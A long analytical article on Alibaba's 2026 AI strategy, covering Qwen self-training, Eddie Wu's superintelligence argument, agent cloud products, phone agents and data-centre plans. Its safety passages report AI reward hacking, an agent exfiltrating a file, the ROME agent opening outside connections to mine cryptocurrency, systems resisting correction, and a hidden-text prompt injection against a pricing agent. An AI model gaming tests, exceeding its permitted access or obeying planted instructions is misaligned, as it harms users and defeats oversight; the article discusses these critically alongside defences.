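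Alibaba's claim of a month without human participation asserts more autonomy than any of these, and it has the least published evidence. It is still believable, because post-training, unlike much other research, has scores that software can check. Alibaba has also released oh-my-cli, a program that Qwen3.8-Max built autonomously over 16 days in the summer. The complete record of that project is on GitHub, according to Tabbit, which reposted Qwen's release notes. Outsiders can follow how the model turned user feedback into tasks, wrote code, ran tests and read the logs. However, the record covers work on software around a model, not model training.

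### The risks of automated training

A system that improves itself by raising its test scores will also get better at fooling the tests. Datawhale cites an early example, EURISKO, a 1981 program that learned to list itself as a contributor to discoveries it had not made. In a later experiment, a model that judged other judges drifted towards giving high scores. AIDE² used hidden tests, which reduced such cheating but did not end it. In a training loop, the damage can last because a trick that gets a high score in one cycle becomes part of the model that later cycles build on.

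The model also writes its own training data. If it has a fault that its tests do not cover, such as a tendency to overstate results, it can pass the fault on through thousands of examples that nobody has read. A new cycle starts every 22 hours, so people have little time to check the examples. A model that runs its own training also needs access to code, data and large numbers of chips for weeks, so it has more opportunity to do harm than a chatbot. In Cohere's October test, another Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, tried to send a file out of an isolated environment.

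Datawhale recommends keeping tests and access permissions where the model cannot change them, hiding some of the tests, and giving people the final veto. It also cites Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to responsibly keep scaling at full speed. Alibaba's announcement mentions data validation, which can catch bad examples, but no hidden tests, limits on the model's access or human review before release. Alibaba may have had all three in place. The safety measures it described for Qwen4-Max in November concerned cyberattacks and weapons, not a model that trains itself.

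## Eddie Wu's argument for superintelligence

李 reported that Wu expects self-improving models to lead to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Most of his September keynote, though, was about the amount of thinking he predicted machines will eventually do, which he used to justify building models, chips and data centres on a very large scale.

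### The argument in steps

No complete transcript of the speech is in general circulation, but the published accounts agree on its outline:

1. Engines first did the work of horses and labourers, and machines now do 99.9% of the world's physical work.
2. Machines do less than 3% of the thinking.
3. Thinking will go the way of physical work, until machines do more than 1,000 times as much of it as all people together.
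4. Expert thinking, now a luxury, will then be a commodity that anyone can buy in bulk.
5. The most important uses of it do not exist yet.
6. The supply has to come first, so Alibaba should build AI models, AI chips and an AI cloud.

Wu supported the fourth step with an argument about supply and demand, described in 锌产业's *吴泳铭的机器智能预言和阿里的云栖时刻* (2026). Human experts are few and take decades to train, so subjects with uncertain returns, such as rare diseases, get little attention. Large numbers of AI agents could work on them continuously. Demand would also no longer depend on population size, because one person could ask for a spaceship and agents would divide the job into millions of smaller ones. Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* reports that Wu expects every specialised field to have millions of AI scientists and experts.

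The fifth step is based on the history of electricity. When Edison opened the Pearl Street power station in New York in 1882, people mainly wanted electricity to replace oil lamps and candles. Washing machines and air conditioners came later. Wu compared AI coding to those first electric lights and said that merely replacing existing work could not create a new era, according to 澎湃新闻's *阿里CEO吴泳铭：计划训练5万亿至10万亿参数新模型* (2026). He also compared tokens to electricity, chips to generators and the cloud to the grid.

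The last step is the weakest, because selling machine thinking may not be a good business even if the world needs far more of it. Suppliers of a commodity compete on price, and much of the profit from electricity went to companies that made or used electrical equipment. Wu's argument is also not a case for superintelligence itself. A million AI scientists no better than competent human ones would add enormously to the world's thinking. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), would count such a group as superintelligent if its combined performance far exceeded that of any existing organisation, but the scientists would have to work together well to achieve that.

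### Checking the numbers

If machines do 1,000 times as much thinking as people, they do 1,000 of every 1,001 parts, or 99.9% of the total. The forecast is therefore the engine figure applied to thinking, and Wu does not seem to have estimated it separately.

The engine figure looks a little high. If a billion people do manual labour at 75 watts for eight hours a day, they average 25 gigawatts. If the world's engines and motors deliver 2,500 gigawatts of useful work, machines do 100 times as much physical work as people, or about 99% of the total. A share of 99.9% would mean they do about 1,000 times as much.

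Accounts also differ on what the 3% is a percentage of. Alibaba Cloud's press release compares machine thinking with human thinking, and so does the Chinese wording that 李 quotes. Yicai Global gives it as a share of all thinking, human and machine. This hardly affects the result:

| Meaning of "3%" | Machine thinking today, if human thinking is 100 | Growth needed to reach 1,000 times human thinking |
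|---|---|---|
| 3% of human thinking | 3 | 33,300-fold |
| 3% of all thinking | 3.09 | 32,300-fold |

Both fit Wu's "tens of thousands of times" if human thinking stays constant. In Yicai Global's translation, the machines' *share* grows by that much, which is impossible because a 3% share can grow only about 33-fold before reaching 100%.

A bigger problem is that Alibaba has not published the unit or method behind Wu's figure, as *阿里的蒸汽机时代* (画画, 2026) points out, and the result depends heavily on that choice. If a person thinks at two tokens per second for 16 hours a day, all 8.3 billion people together produce about 960 trillion tokens a day. In October 2025 Google alone was processing about 43 trillion a day, or 4.5% of that, so by this measure the world's machines had already passed 3%.

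Counting arithmetic operations gives a much lower figure. One common estimate puts the brain at 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the speed of one Nvidia H200. If the world had 30 million chips of that speed, machines would do about 0.4% as much thinking as people. To do 1,000 times as much as people, they would need 280,000 times as much computing power.

Neither unit measures the quality of the thinking. The updated Qwen3.8-Max writes more than twice as many tokens as models of similar price, which would count as more than twice as much thinking even if its answers were no better. Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba Cloud, said twelve days before the keynote that AI might one day do the same task with a tenth of the tokens, according to Yicai's *阿里云创始人王坚最新发声* (2026). The measured amount of thinking would then fall by 90% for the same work.

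画画 treats the number as a strategic assumption about the size of the market and compares it to horsepower, which James Watt used to sell steam engines to people who knew what a horse could do. The comparison is apt but too favorable to Wu, because a buyer could test Watt's claim by weighing the water an engine lifted.

### How fast, and with what electricity

Wu gave no date for the forecast. A 33,000-fold increase takes about 15 doublings, or 15 years if machine thinking doubles every year. If it grew tenfold a year, the increase would take about four and a half years. The Chinese insurer Ping An's daily token use rose from about 30 billion to over 300 billion in less than a year, 画画 reports. However, one company's early growth is weak evidence of how fast machine thinking will grow worldwide.

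Electricity generation grew far more slowly. According to 李, Wu said the electricity the world generated in a year around 1900 would last only two hours today. That implies growth of about 4,400-fold in about 125 years, and Wu predicts nearly eight times as much growth for thinking.

More data centres can supply only a small part of a 33,000-fold increase in AI thinking. Suppose the world's AI data centres now draw 30 gigawatts. At today's efficiency, the increase would require about a million gigawatts, some 280 times the world's average electricity output. Even if AI used as much electricity as the whole world does now, it would have to do nearly 300 times as much thinking per watt as it does today. Alibaba's target of more than 20 gigawatts by 2032 is tiny by comparison, so the forecast depends mostly on better chips and models. Ping An's figures are consistent with this, since its token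 use rose tenfold while its computing power less than doubled.

### What changed since 2025

Superintelligence was the main subject of Wu's previous Apsara speech, in September 2025. He said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, was only the starting point. AI would reach superintelligence in three stages, he said, first learning from people, then assisting them by using tools and acting on its own, and finally surpassing them by improving itself. At a conference in Wuzhen later that year, he listed the stages as intelligent emergence, AGI and superintelligence, according to TMTPOST's *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (2025).

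The speech was unusual in China. In *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou*, afraw called Wu the country's first evangelist for superintelligence and described Chinese AI technologists in general as thoroughly practical. The research firm Forrester said that superintelligence was "still too far away" and that AGI wasn't close either, and preferred to discuss Alibaba's cloud products. Alibaba's own English summary of the conference doesn't mention superintelligence.

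Superintelligence was still the goal for Qwen in 2026, but Wu talked mostly about "machine intelligence" and "machine thinking", and avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for much of the speech. Wang had similarly said in September that people should understand AI as machine intelligence, not as an artificial copy of human intelligence.

Wu's business analogy changed too. In 2025 he called large models the next operating system and the AI cloud the next computer, and wanted Qwen to be "the Android of the AI era", Jiemian reported. An operating system makes money by attracting developers who then find it hard to leave. The new analogy is to a power company, which makes money by selling as much electricity as it can. This fits a company about to spend heavily on data centres, as well as AI agents, which use far more tokens than chatbots.

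Wu's argument also changed on self-improvement, which he placed in the last stage in 2025. A year later, Alibaba reported that Qwen3.8-Max had run its own training experiments for a month, but the results showed only that post-training had improved, not that the process speeds itself up.

### Where the comparison with engines works

Early steam engines support Wu's point that a new technology can look unimportant for a long time. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 turned only about 1% of its fuel's energy into work, and mine owners used it to pump water because they had coal to spare. Steam supplied 5.9% of Britain's combined wind, water and steam power in 1760, according to figures from the economic historian Nicholas Crafts that 画画 cites. It matched water around 1830 and had reached almost 90% of the total by 1870. A share under 3% is therefore no reason to dismiss machine thinking, but it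 isn't evidence for the forecast either, since technologies that stayed small also started with small shares.

The history of electricity is less favourable to Wu's argument. The historian Paul David found that early factory owners replaced a central steam engine with one large electric motor but kept all the old shafts and belts, and productivity hardly changed. The gains came when owners put a small motor in each machine and rearranged the factory around the order of the work. Companies that use AI to write reports faster, but leave their approvals and databases as they were, may be at the same early stage. Wu can fairly cite this as a reason for patience, but Alibaba has to pay for its data centres while customers are still rearranging their work.

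### Where it breaks down

Two 100-horsepower engines can pump as much water as one 200-horsepower engine, but intellectual work may not add up in the same way. A thousand mediocre attempts at a proof may be worth nothing, whereas one good attempt settles the matter. This objection is weaker where software can check the answers, as in much of coding and mathematics, because agents can make many attempts and keep the one that passes.

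A harder problem is that people could hand over almost all their physical work to engines and still choose where the train went. Thinking, however, includes setting goals, noticing that a goal was a mistake, and judging whether the job has been done properly. If machines do 99.9% of the thinking, either they do much of this too or people do it with the remaining 0.1%.

Even if people did nothing except check machines, each hour of human thought would have to cover 1,000 hours of machine thought. In an eight-hour day, one person would have to check the equivalent of 11 months of nonstop work by one agent. People would have to rely on other machines to do most of the checking, and would then need some reason to trust those machines.

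Hsiao-Wuen Hon, a former chairman of Microsoft's Asia-Pacific research and development group, argues that setting direction, making judgements and taking responsibility will remain human functions, according to 科技日报's *AI时代人类智慧将更具价值* (2026). This is a reasonable view of what people should keep doing, but the prediction that they will keep doing it needs an argument, because companies save money whenever they let an agent make another decision without waiting for a person.

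### Does more capable AI make people more powerful?

In September 2026 Wu repeated his claim from a year earlier that "the more capable AI becomes, the more powerful humanity will be". Yicai Global reports that he ended by describing a future in which machines take on heavy workloads and people have more time to create and enjoy life.

Engines did make people more powerful, but they also made horses redundant. People whose physical labor had lost its value could move into work that needed thought. Wu forecasts that machines will take over that work too, so we can't infer from the history of engines what work people would do next.

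The word "humanity" also obscures who gains the power. In *AI无法取代人，是一种“修辞性的安慰”吗？* (徐贲, 2026), the scholar Xu Ben raises this problem about a similar remark by Nvidia's Jensen Huang, that AI amplifies human ability without changing human purpose. Xu objects that humans have no single, noble purpose. Thieves have purposes too, and a technology that amplifies everyone's abilities also amplifies theirs.

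The same month, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development of AI models. *Alibaba says its new Zhenwu V900 is China's most powerful AI chip* presents Wu's statement as a direct answer to Amodei, though Wu doesn't name him in the quoted passage. The statement doesn't rebut him, because someone can believe that AI will make people much more powerful and still want to go slowly to learn how to control it first. Wu would need to show either that control will keep up with capability at the current pace or that delay would do more harm than good. His example of rare diseases could support the second argument, since patients would die during a delay.

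Amodei is not neutral, since a slowdown that bound every company equally would tend to preserve Anthropic's lead. But researchers outside Anthropic share the concern. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, the Tsinghua University computer scientist Andrew Yao and others warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. Training rewards behaviour that scores well, which may differ from what the developers wanted. A system pursuing the wrong goal would have reason to avoid being corrected or switched off, because either would stop it from reaching that goal. A more capable system would be better at both scoring well and avoiding correction.

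The historian Yuval Noah Harari, another author of that paper, puts more of the blame on people. In *赫拉利：人类不必赢过AI，但知道去哪需要智慧* (2026), he says the danger comes from people handing key decisions to AI for the sake of efficiency, competition and convenience. He also objects to AI leaders who call the outcome inevitable, because this relieves them of responsibility for it. The objection applies to Wu, who says the transfer of 99.9% of thinking will happen, although his own company is helping to decide whether it does.

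Wu and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, both expect enormous change but disagree about whether a good result requires restraint. Clark told an International Monetary Fund audience in October that the singularity, a period of runaway technological change, was in its early stages. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) expects that humanity can share the benefits if it shows foresight and restraint.

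### The agreement to talk

No company or country can slow down for long if its rivals don't. In the week of the conference, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng agreed that their governments would start talks on AI and seek a shared view of its aims and dangers, according to *Alibaba says its new Zhenwu V900 is China’s most powerful AI chip*. Xi Jinping was due in Washington for a state visit the day after Wu's speech.

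The agreement sets no limits on models or chips. The two governments had already held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That commitment was narrow and required neither side to give up much. Slowing the development of models would be a major sacrifice for both, and each would want to verify that the other was complying.

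### What Alibaba has published on safety

In December 2024 Alibaba and 16 other Chinese companies signed voluntary commitments drawn up by a national industry alliance. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, and support research on the safety of advanced systems. Alibaba did not sign the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul that year, though its Chinese competitor Zhipu did.

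Much of Alibaba's published safety work concerns harmful content. Qwen3Guard, a set of models it released in September 2025, labels prompts and answers as safe, controversial or unsafe, and one version checks an answer token by token as another model writes it. The safety training Alibaba described for Qwen4-Max in November 2026 dealt with cyberattacks and weapons. These measures address people who misuse a model, and they offer less protection against an agent that does something nobody asked for through commands that may each look harmless.

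The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, gave Alibaba Cloud a D− in its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, the lowest grade among eight companies. No company scored above C+. The institute found that the three leading companies were furthest ahead of the rest in risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. The grade is a year old and depends partly on what companies disclose, so good safety work that Alibaba kept private would not have raised it much.

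*Let It Flow*, a technical report by Alibaba researchers on an agent model called ROME, describes a case in which the agent went beyond its instructions. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, and the researchers traced it to the agent. It had opened a connection to an outside machine and used some of the processors to mine cryptocurrency, neither of which its tasks required. The researchers responded by building training data to make the model safer and easier to control.

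## Cloud services for AI agents and the Qwen platform for phones

ROME could mine cryptocurrency because its training tasks gave it a computer and internet access. Most useful agents need both, and companies want to rent them along with the model. Alibaba Cloud sells these services as an "agentic cloud", which it upgraded at the September conference. It also launched Qwen Intelligence, which phone makers can use to build agents that operate a phone's apps.

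### Why agents load a cloud differently

A chatbot's request ends when the user gets the answer. 钛媒体's *Agentic Cloud，阿里云如何接住模型之后的生意* describes how an agent may have to wait for another company's system, create files partway through a task and change its plan, and may still be working after the user has closed the window. The cloud has to keep the agent's files, progress and permissions throughout. Much of the work also runs on ordinary processors, because opening a web page or compiling a program involves no large matrix multiplications.

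Agents also read far more than they write. A model retains nothing between steps, so the software resends the full record of the task each time. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens. The model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and so on, for a total of 2.55 million, although the finished record is only 100,000 tokens long. Doubling the number of steps would roughly quadruple the reading.

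Agents are easier to serve than people in one respect, because many of their jobs can wait. leonliao, who writes a newsletter on China, expects agents to queue tasks at night and notes that Alibaba introduced peak and off-peak token prices for QoderWork, its agent product, in June.

### Model, harness and context

Alibaba arranged its cloud around three parts of an agent. The model selects the next step. The harness is the software that passes the model's requests to tools, returns the results, retries failed steps and enforces limits. The context is everything the model receives for the task, including instructions, company data and the record of earlier steps.

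Li Feifei, Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer (not the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li), argues that companies need all three. If an agent quotes the wrong price, a better model fixes the problem only if the agent reasoned badly, not if it read last year's price list or called a pricing tool that failed.

The cloud has a separate layer for each part: AI Native Cloud for the model, Agent Native Cloud for the harness, and Context Engine for the context. Some of this predates September. Alibaba (2026) had shown an Agent-Native Cloud suite in Shanghai in July, and Pandaily's *Alibaba Cloud's Ambition Is Not Agent Builder* (2026) covers Agent Studio, an August product that already ran agents for companies and gave those agents memory.

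### Training and storage

AI Native Cloud covers training, inference, storage and the HPN 8.0 Pro network. Its Platform for AI (PAI) connects the stages of reinforcement learning for agents. When the stages run separately, some expensive chips sit idle while others finish their work. PAI also stores calculations that several attempts at a task share, and keeps old attempts so that the model can learn from them again.

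Media OutReach Newswire carried Alibaba's claim that PAI completed "state-of-the-art model training in just five days" while post-training Qwen models. The claim doesn't include a comparison, the model's size or the number of chips used, and five days on 1,000 chips would be a very different achievement from five days on 50,000.

Alibaba also says its new file storage system, CPFS, helped cut companies' AI storage costs by 69%, again without naming the system it replaced. A company that already moves old files to cheaper drives could save much less than one that keeps everything on fast drives. Storage is also usually a small part of AI spending. If it makes up 5% of a company's training costs, a 69% cut saves about 3.5% of the total.

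### AgentCore

AgentCore, the main product in Agent Native Cloud, is a platform for building, running and monitoring a company's agents. It runs each agent in a sandbox, an isolated computer where a bad command can do only limited damage. It also saves the agent's progress, because an agent that crashed after placing an order might otherwise place it again when it restarted.

The most detailed figures on the sandboxes come from Alibaba's work with the model developer MiniMax. MiniMax trains its models by having them edit code, compile it and run the tests, with a sandbox for every attempt. According to 钛媒体, it needs to scale from on the order of 100,000 sandboxes to a million within a minute. Alibaba's service can start on the order of 100,000 sandboxes a minute and run about a million at once. At exactly 100,000 a minute, adding 900,000 would take nine minutes, so either the service starts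 them faster than that or MiniMax has to wait longer than it needs to.

A new Alibaba sandbox takes one to two seconds to start, or under 100 milliseconds if it is preloaded. According to Forrester's *A Tale of Two Engines*, Tencent's sandbox starts in about 100 milliseconds, and Tencent can run hundreds of thousands of agents at once. Both companies' figures seem to be their own, and they are close enough that startup speed is unlikely to decide which cloud a customer picks.

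Amazon and Microsoft sell much the same services as Alibaba, under the names Bedrock AgentCore and Foundry Agent Service. The research firm Omdia named Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Alibaba as the four leaders in agent clouds in Asia and Oceania. *Omdia Market Radar* ranked Alibaba Cloud highest in six of nine categories, including security, according to Alibaba Cloud's own summary. That is a good result, but it covers only one region.

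On 2 December Alibaba upgraded AgentCore to support the main open-source harnesses and trace a task across several agents, according to IT之家's *阿里云升级AgentCore并推出多款新工具，每单交付耗时降低约75%* (2026). Support for outside harnesses should make it easier for customers to leave AgentCore. Tracing helps a company find which step failed, which was waiting and which used the most tokens.

At the same event Zhou Qi, who runs Alibaba's cloud-native application platform, said a new software feature takes about 20 days to reach users, of which programming takes two. Using AI to program ten times as fast therefore saves only 1.8 days, or 9%. Alibaba said its new development tools cut delivery time per job by about 75% in its own test. For a 20-day feature, that would save 15 days, at least 13 of them from agreeing requirements, testing and release. An agent can speed up testing, but people spend some of those days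 waiting for others to decide, and I doubt that most companies would get close to 75%.

### The Yitian processors

These sandboxes need general-purpose processors, so Alibaba presented two new ones at the conference along with the V900. Both are due in 2027. The Yitian 720 will have faster cores, more of them in the same space and better energy efficiency than the Yitian 710, T-Head's server processor from 2021, but Alibaba gave no figures for these improvements. The Yitian 730 will be the first with a core that T-Head designed itself, whereas the 710 uses cores from the British company Arm.

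Alibaba expects the 730 to score up to 40% higher than the 710 on SPECint2017 per gigahertz. SPECint2017 is a standard set of programs that work with whole numbers, such as compilers and file compression. Dividing the score by the clock speed shows how much work a core does per clock cycle, but the processor's speed also depends on how many cycles it runs per second. The 710 runs at up to 3.2 gigahertz, so if the 730 ran at 2.6, a 40% gain per cycle would make each core only 14% faster. The 710 will also be about six years old by then, so beating it is a modest goal.

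Citi also expects the world market for such processors to grow from $29 billion in 2025 to $300 billion in 2030, partly because of personal agents, according to 申 in *首发｜升级个人AI助理，千问将推出Personal Agent「千问Go！」*.

### Memory and company data

Context Engine supplies agents with current data and long-term memory. It draws on OpenLake, which stores text, images, tables and other data and lets databases and AI software work on the same copy. A related product, ApsaraLakebase, keeps earlier versions of the data, so a company can check what information an agent had when it made a decision.

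Alibaba says the memory reduces token use by up to 67%. In the 50-step task above, the model read an average of 51,000 tokens per step. A 67% reduction would bring that down to about 17,000, which seems achievable if the engine picks out only the relevant passages from the record.

But sending fewer tokens doesn't always lower the bill. Cloud providers usually charge much less for text the model has just processed, because they can reuse stored calculations as long as the beginning of the text hasn't changed. If reused tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, resending the whole record costs as much as 345,000 new tokens. An engine that swapped passages at every step might lose that discount, and its 840,000 tokens would then cost more than twice as much. The engine can also leave out a passage the agent needs.

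Alibaba's customers report gains from giving their agents better context, mostly at Alibaba's own events. The carmaker XPeng said the time from finding a defect to fixing it had fallen from two days to ten minutes. In XPeng's design work, 83.3% of the agent's first attempts met the company's rules, so a person still has to catch the other one in six. The baby-goods retailer Kidswant runs more than 300 agents on Context Lake, a product Alibaba launched in December, and saw sales per customer rise by almost 6.6%. Kidswant has not compared these customers with similar ones the agents did not serve, so the rise may have other causes.

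### One quotation, from login to audit record

The packaging company Fulika shows how these parts work together. According to 财经网's *千问办公发布企业级Agent基础设施“企业上下文”，让Agent懂企业懂业务* (2026), each Fulika salesperson handles more than 300 customer inquiries a day and must deal with six departments. Fulika uses one agent to match products to inquiries, another to calculate prices and a third to draw up contracts. They run on QwenWork, an office product that Alibaba (2026) released as a public beta in August. AgentCore has similar controls for companies that build their own agents.

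Say a customer asks for 5,000 boxes. The pricing agent logs in under its own identity, with a department, a responsible manager, a list of duties and an expiry date. The system records which salesperson started the job and gives the agent only the rights it needs. For example, the agent can read the price rules and this customer's orders, but not the payroll.

The context service then sends the model the current price rules and the customer's last few orders. The model writes a structured request for the price instead of calculating it, in effect "price of product 114, quantity 5,000, delivery to Ningbo". The harness checks that the agent may use the pricing tool, runs the tool and returns the result. If the customer wants a discount above a set limit, the job stops until a manager approves it.

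The contract agent reads the agreed price from the shared context and starts the approval process. The system can also save the customer's preference for Monday deliveries. The audit record lists who started the task, what data the agents used and what they did. If the price is wrong, an administrator can check whether the price rules were out of date or the model misread them, and can switch the agent off.

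Human approval works only if the approver has time to read each request. A salesperson who receives 300 inquiries in an eight-hour day gets one every 96 seconds. If one in 20 needs approval, a manager with ten such salespeople has 150 decisions to make every day and will soon be approving most of them without reading them.

### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

None of these permissions stops an attack called indirect prompt injection. A model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of tokens and can't reliably tell them apart. An attacker posing as a customer could send Fulika an inquiry with a line in white text telling the agent to attach the prices other customers pay. The agent is allowed to read prices and send replies, so each action looks legitimate. *Not What You've Signed Up For* (Greshake et al., 2023) demonstrated this kind of attack on Microsoft's Bing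 Chat with text hidden in a web page.

Alibaba's defences work at several levels. leonliao mentions an Agent Security Center and an Agent Firewall in Alibaba Cloud's documentation. QwenWork has a security centre, which can block risky operations or hold them for approval. Alibaba Cloud's *People and Agents Finally Share One CLI* introduces ANOLISA, a layer on top of Linux that adds guardrails for agents.

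Filters for suspicious text help against careless attackers, but a determined one can keep rewording the message. If a filter stops 99% of attempts, an attacker who sends 100 different messages has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. It is safer to restrict which abilities an agent can combine, so that an agent that reads messages from strangers cannot also send out confidential data without approval. Controls outside the model matter for the same reason, as in the ROME case, where an ordinary firewall detected the traffic.

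### Qwen Intelligence and Honor

Qwen Intelligence includes models adapted to phones and ready-made agents, which phone makers can put into their own assistants. Honor, a large Chinese phone maker, is the first partner. *Alibaba Launches Qwen Intelligence to Power Next-Generation Agentic Smartphones* (Zhang, 2026) names the Magic9 series and the Robot Phone as the first devices to use Qwen Intelligence. Alibaba vice president Steven Hoi said the company "will not manufacture phone hardware" (Yicai Global, *Alibaba Launches New Qwen AI Phone Solution With Honor as First Adopter*).

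An agent on a phone can operate other companies' apps in three ways.

| Method | What the agent does | What the app's owner has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| App interface | sends a structured request, such as "book flight, 29 September" | build the interface and open it to the agent | only the functions on offer work |
| Screen | reads an image of the screen, taps a button, reads the next image | nothing, but it can block the agent | slow, and a new layout can confuse it |
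| Another agent | describes the task to the app company's own agent | build that agent | the two models can misunderstand each other |

Honor uses the first two. DoNews' *MagicOS 11发布* reports that Honor's assistant, YOYO, connects to more than 10,000 outside AI services, and Fang Fei, who heads Honor's product line, listed screen operation among the skills Honor and Alibaba are developing together. Alibaba offers the third in its Qwen app. In August, Alibaba let outside companies add their own agents to the app, and one from the courier SF Express can look up a user's saved address and arrange a delivery, according to China Economic Review's *Alibaba opens Qwen to AI agent developers* (2026).

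The screen method works without the cooperation of app owners, which annoys them. Apps that earn money from advertisements lose it when a program views the screen instead of a person, and apps that handle payments can't easily tell a helpful agent from a thief's. ByteDance's Doubao first tried to operate phones by imitating taps and ran into limits on its permissions in apps, 凤凰网 reported. Phone makers have a stronger position because they control the operating system, but app owners can still refuse to work with them.

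Alibaba is on both sides of this dispute. It wants its agents to work in everyone's apps, and it also owns some of the apps that other companies most want their agents to use, including the shopping site Taobao and the map service Amap.

### What Honor measured and what reviewers tested

Honor released MagicOS 11, the operating system with the new YOYO, on 15 September and the Magic9 phones on 28 September. The main figure given for YOYO is 91.8%, but accounts differ on what it measures. In September 凤凰网 reported that YOYO understood 91.8% of requests, with 93% for simple tasks and 87% for complex ones. In November Xinhua reported that YOYO completed tasks with 91.8% accuracy, and credited five specialised models that Honor had built with Qwen.

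The September figures are consistent only if about 80% of the test tasks were simple, so the overall score is a poor measure of how YOYO handles the long jobs that Honor advertises. 凤凰网 also reported a completion rate of 90.4%. If that rate covers only the tasks YOYO had understood, YOYO finished 83% of all tasks correctly.

Honor says YOYO can carry out more than 100 steps in a row. To finish 90.4% of 100-step tasks, it would have to get each step right 99.9% of the time. At 99% per step, it would finish only 37%. An agent that notices its mistakes and retries can finish more tasks than this, but the 90.4% figure probably comes mostly from much shorter tasks.

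The most detailed hands-on test, in 智东西's *巨头鏖战AI智能体终端，用Agent重做一遍操作系统，荣耀先交卷了* (2026), took place before the phones came out. The reviewer asked YOYO to book a flight from Beijing to Dali, plan a five-day trip, save the plan as a note and set a packing reminder. YOYO went through dozens of steps, and the reviewer touched the screen only to confirm at the end. The demonstration is impressive, but it is a single success reported in an enthusiastic article based partly on interviews with Honor's managers.

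Reviewers of the finished phone were more interested in the cameras. *Обзор Honor Magic 9 Pro Max* (Макаров, 2026) compared the phone to an iPhone and highlighted its video mode, and *I Got My Hands On The Honor Magic 9 Pro Max* (Jewiss, 2026) focused on its two 200-megapixel cameras and imaging chip. The series was among the first to receive China's network certification for "AI agent phones", according to 爱范儿's *荣耀 Magic9 全系列获“首批 AI 智能体手机”入网认证* (2026). No one seems to have independently measured YOYO's success rate by early December, and Xinhua warned that figures like Honor's come mostly from manufacturers' own tests and public rankings.

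It is also unclear how much Alibaba contributes to YOYO's performance. Honor had been working on phone assistants for years, and MagicOS 11 came out a week before Alibaba announced Qwen Intelligence. Honor also connects YOYO to Doubao, China Mobile's Lingxi and Google's Gemini, so Alibaba is one of several suppliers.

Xinhua raised three further problems with agents that work across apps: account security, responsibility for payments and privacy. Asking the user to confirm, as YOYO did with the flight, prevents many wrong payments, but only if the confirmation correctly shows what the agent is about to buy. Confirmation doesn't settle who pays when a user approves a flight on the wrong date because the agent misread a page. The screen method intrudes most on privacy, since an agent looking for a delivery time in a chat also sees the rest of the conversation, including messages from people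 who never agreed to this.

### Qwen Go

On 13 October Alibaba announced Qwen Go, a personal agent inside the Qwen app, according to 三言科技's *千问推出个人AI助理「千问Go！」* (2026). It works on a cloud computer, so it doesn't need a particular phone and can spend a long time on a task.

申 describes two cases that users shared. In one, a user wanted compensation for a delayed flight but couldn't remember which flight it was. Qwen Go checked four orders with four airlines and identified the flight with help from customer service. It tried to phone the airline, got stuck in the automatic voice system and switched to a text chat on the booking platform. The platform offered only vouchers worth 70 yuan (about $10), which the user didn't want. After several more messages, Qwen Go got the same amount in cash. In the other, it found that the price of a pan the user had bought on Taobao had dropped, and recovered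 the 52-yuan difference.

People tend to share successes, so these cases don't show how often Qwen Go fails. But such agents are useful for pursuing claims too small to be worth a person's time. If millions of people start using agents this way, travel companies and shops will pay out more and receive far more complaints. They may respond by using their own agents or by making it harder for customers' agents to reach customer service.

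Meta's Muse works similarly, with its own computer and browser in the cloud. Alibaba's advantage is that it owns many of the services its customers use. With the user's permission, Qwen Go can use personal data from Taobao, Amap, the ticket seller Damai and the file-storage service Quark, according to IT之家's *阿里AI智能体“千问Go！”上线“我的应用”功能* (2026). In late October, the version that operates a cloud phone or computer was still open only to invited testers. Its users have to trust Alibaba with more than their data, because an agent logged in to their accounts can also act in their name.

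Alibaba's ownership of the shops also creates a conflict of interest. Morgan Stanley, which 申 cites, expects consumer AI in China to earn most of its money from advertising and sales commissions. An agent that recovers 52 yuan from a Taobao seller is clearly working for the user, but when it chooses which pan to buy, Alibaba may earn more from one seller than another. A user who has handed over the search won't see the pans the agent rejected.

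## Twenty gigawatts by 2032: the plan, its cost and investors' response

Alibaba plans for the data centres its cloud business operates worldwide to exceed 20 gigawatts of capacity by 2032, according to China Daily's *Alibaba targets 20 GW of global data-center capacity by 2032* (2026). Eddie Wu announced the target on 22 September and said the company would go all-in on building. Two months later, he told analysts that the target might have to be lower.

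### What a gigawatt measures

A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts. A data centre's capacity in gigawatts is the maximum power it can draw, as Sean (2026) explains in *Alibaba Cloud*. Actual consumption is usually lower. Data centres drawing 20 gigawatts all year would use about 175 billion kilowatt-hours, a little under 2% of the electricity China consumed in 2025.

Alibaba has not said whether its 20-gigawatt figure includes cooling and power-supply losses. If it does, and these take a fifth of the total, 16 gigawatts would be left for computers. The company also has not said how much of the capacity is for AI chips and how much is for the ordinary servers that run online shops, databases and agents' sandboxes.

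Gigawatts are also a poor measure of computing power. Nvidia's B200 does about 3.5 times as much arithmetic per watt as Huawei's Atlas 350 card, so 20 gigawatts of Huawei's cards would match about 6 gigawatts of B200s. A Chinese company therefore needs more power than an American one to do the same work.

### How fast Alibaba would have to build

Alibaba doesn't publish its present capacity, but Wu said in a September 2025 speech that Alibaba Cloud's data centres would use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022. If the 20-gigawatt target is the same goal in another unit, Alibaba had about 2 gigawatts in 2022. It has built a lot since then, so 3 to 5 gigawatts is a reasonable guess for the end of 2026.

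| Capacity at the end of 2026 (a guess) | Yearly growth needed | Average added each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 gigawatts | 37% | 2.8 gigawatts |
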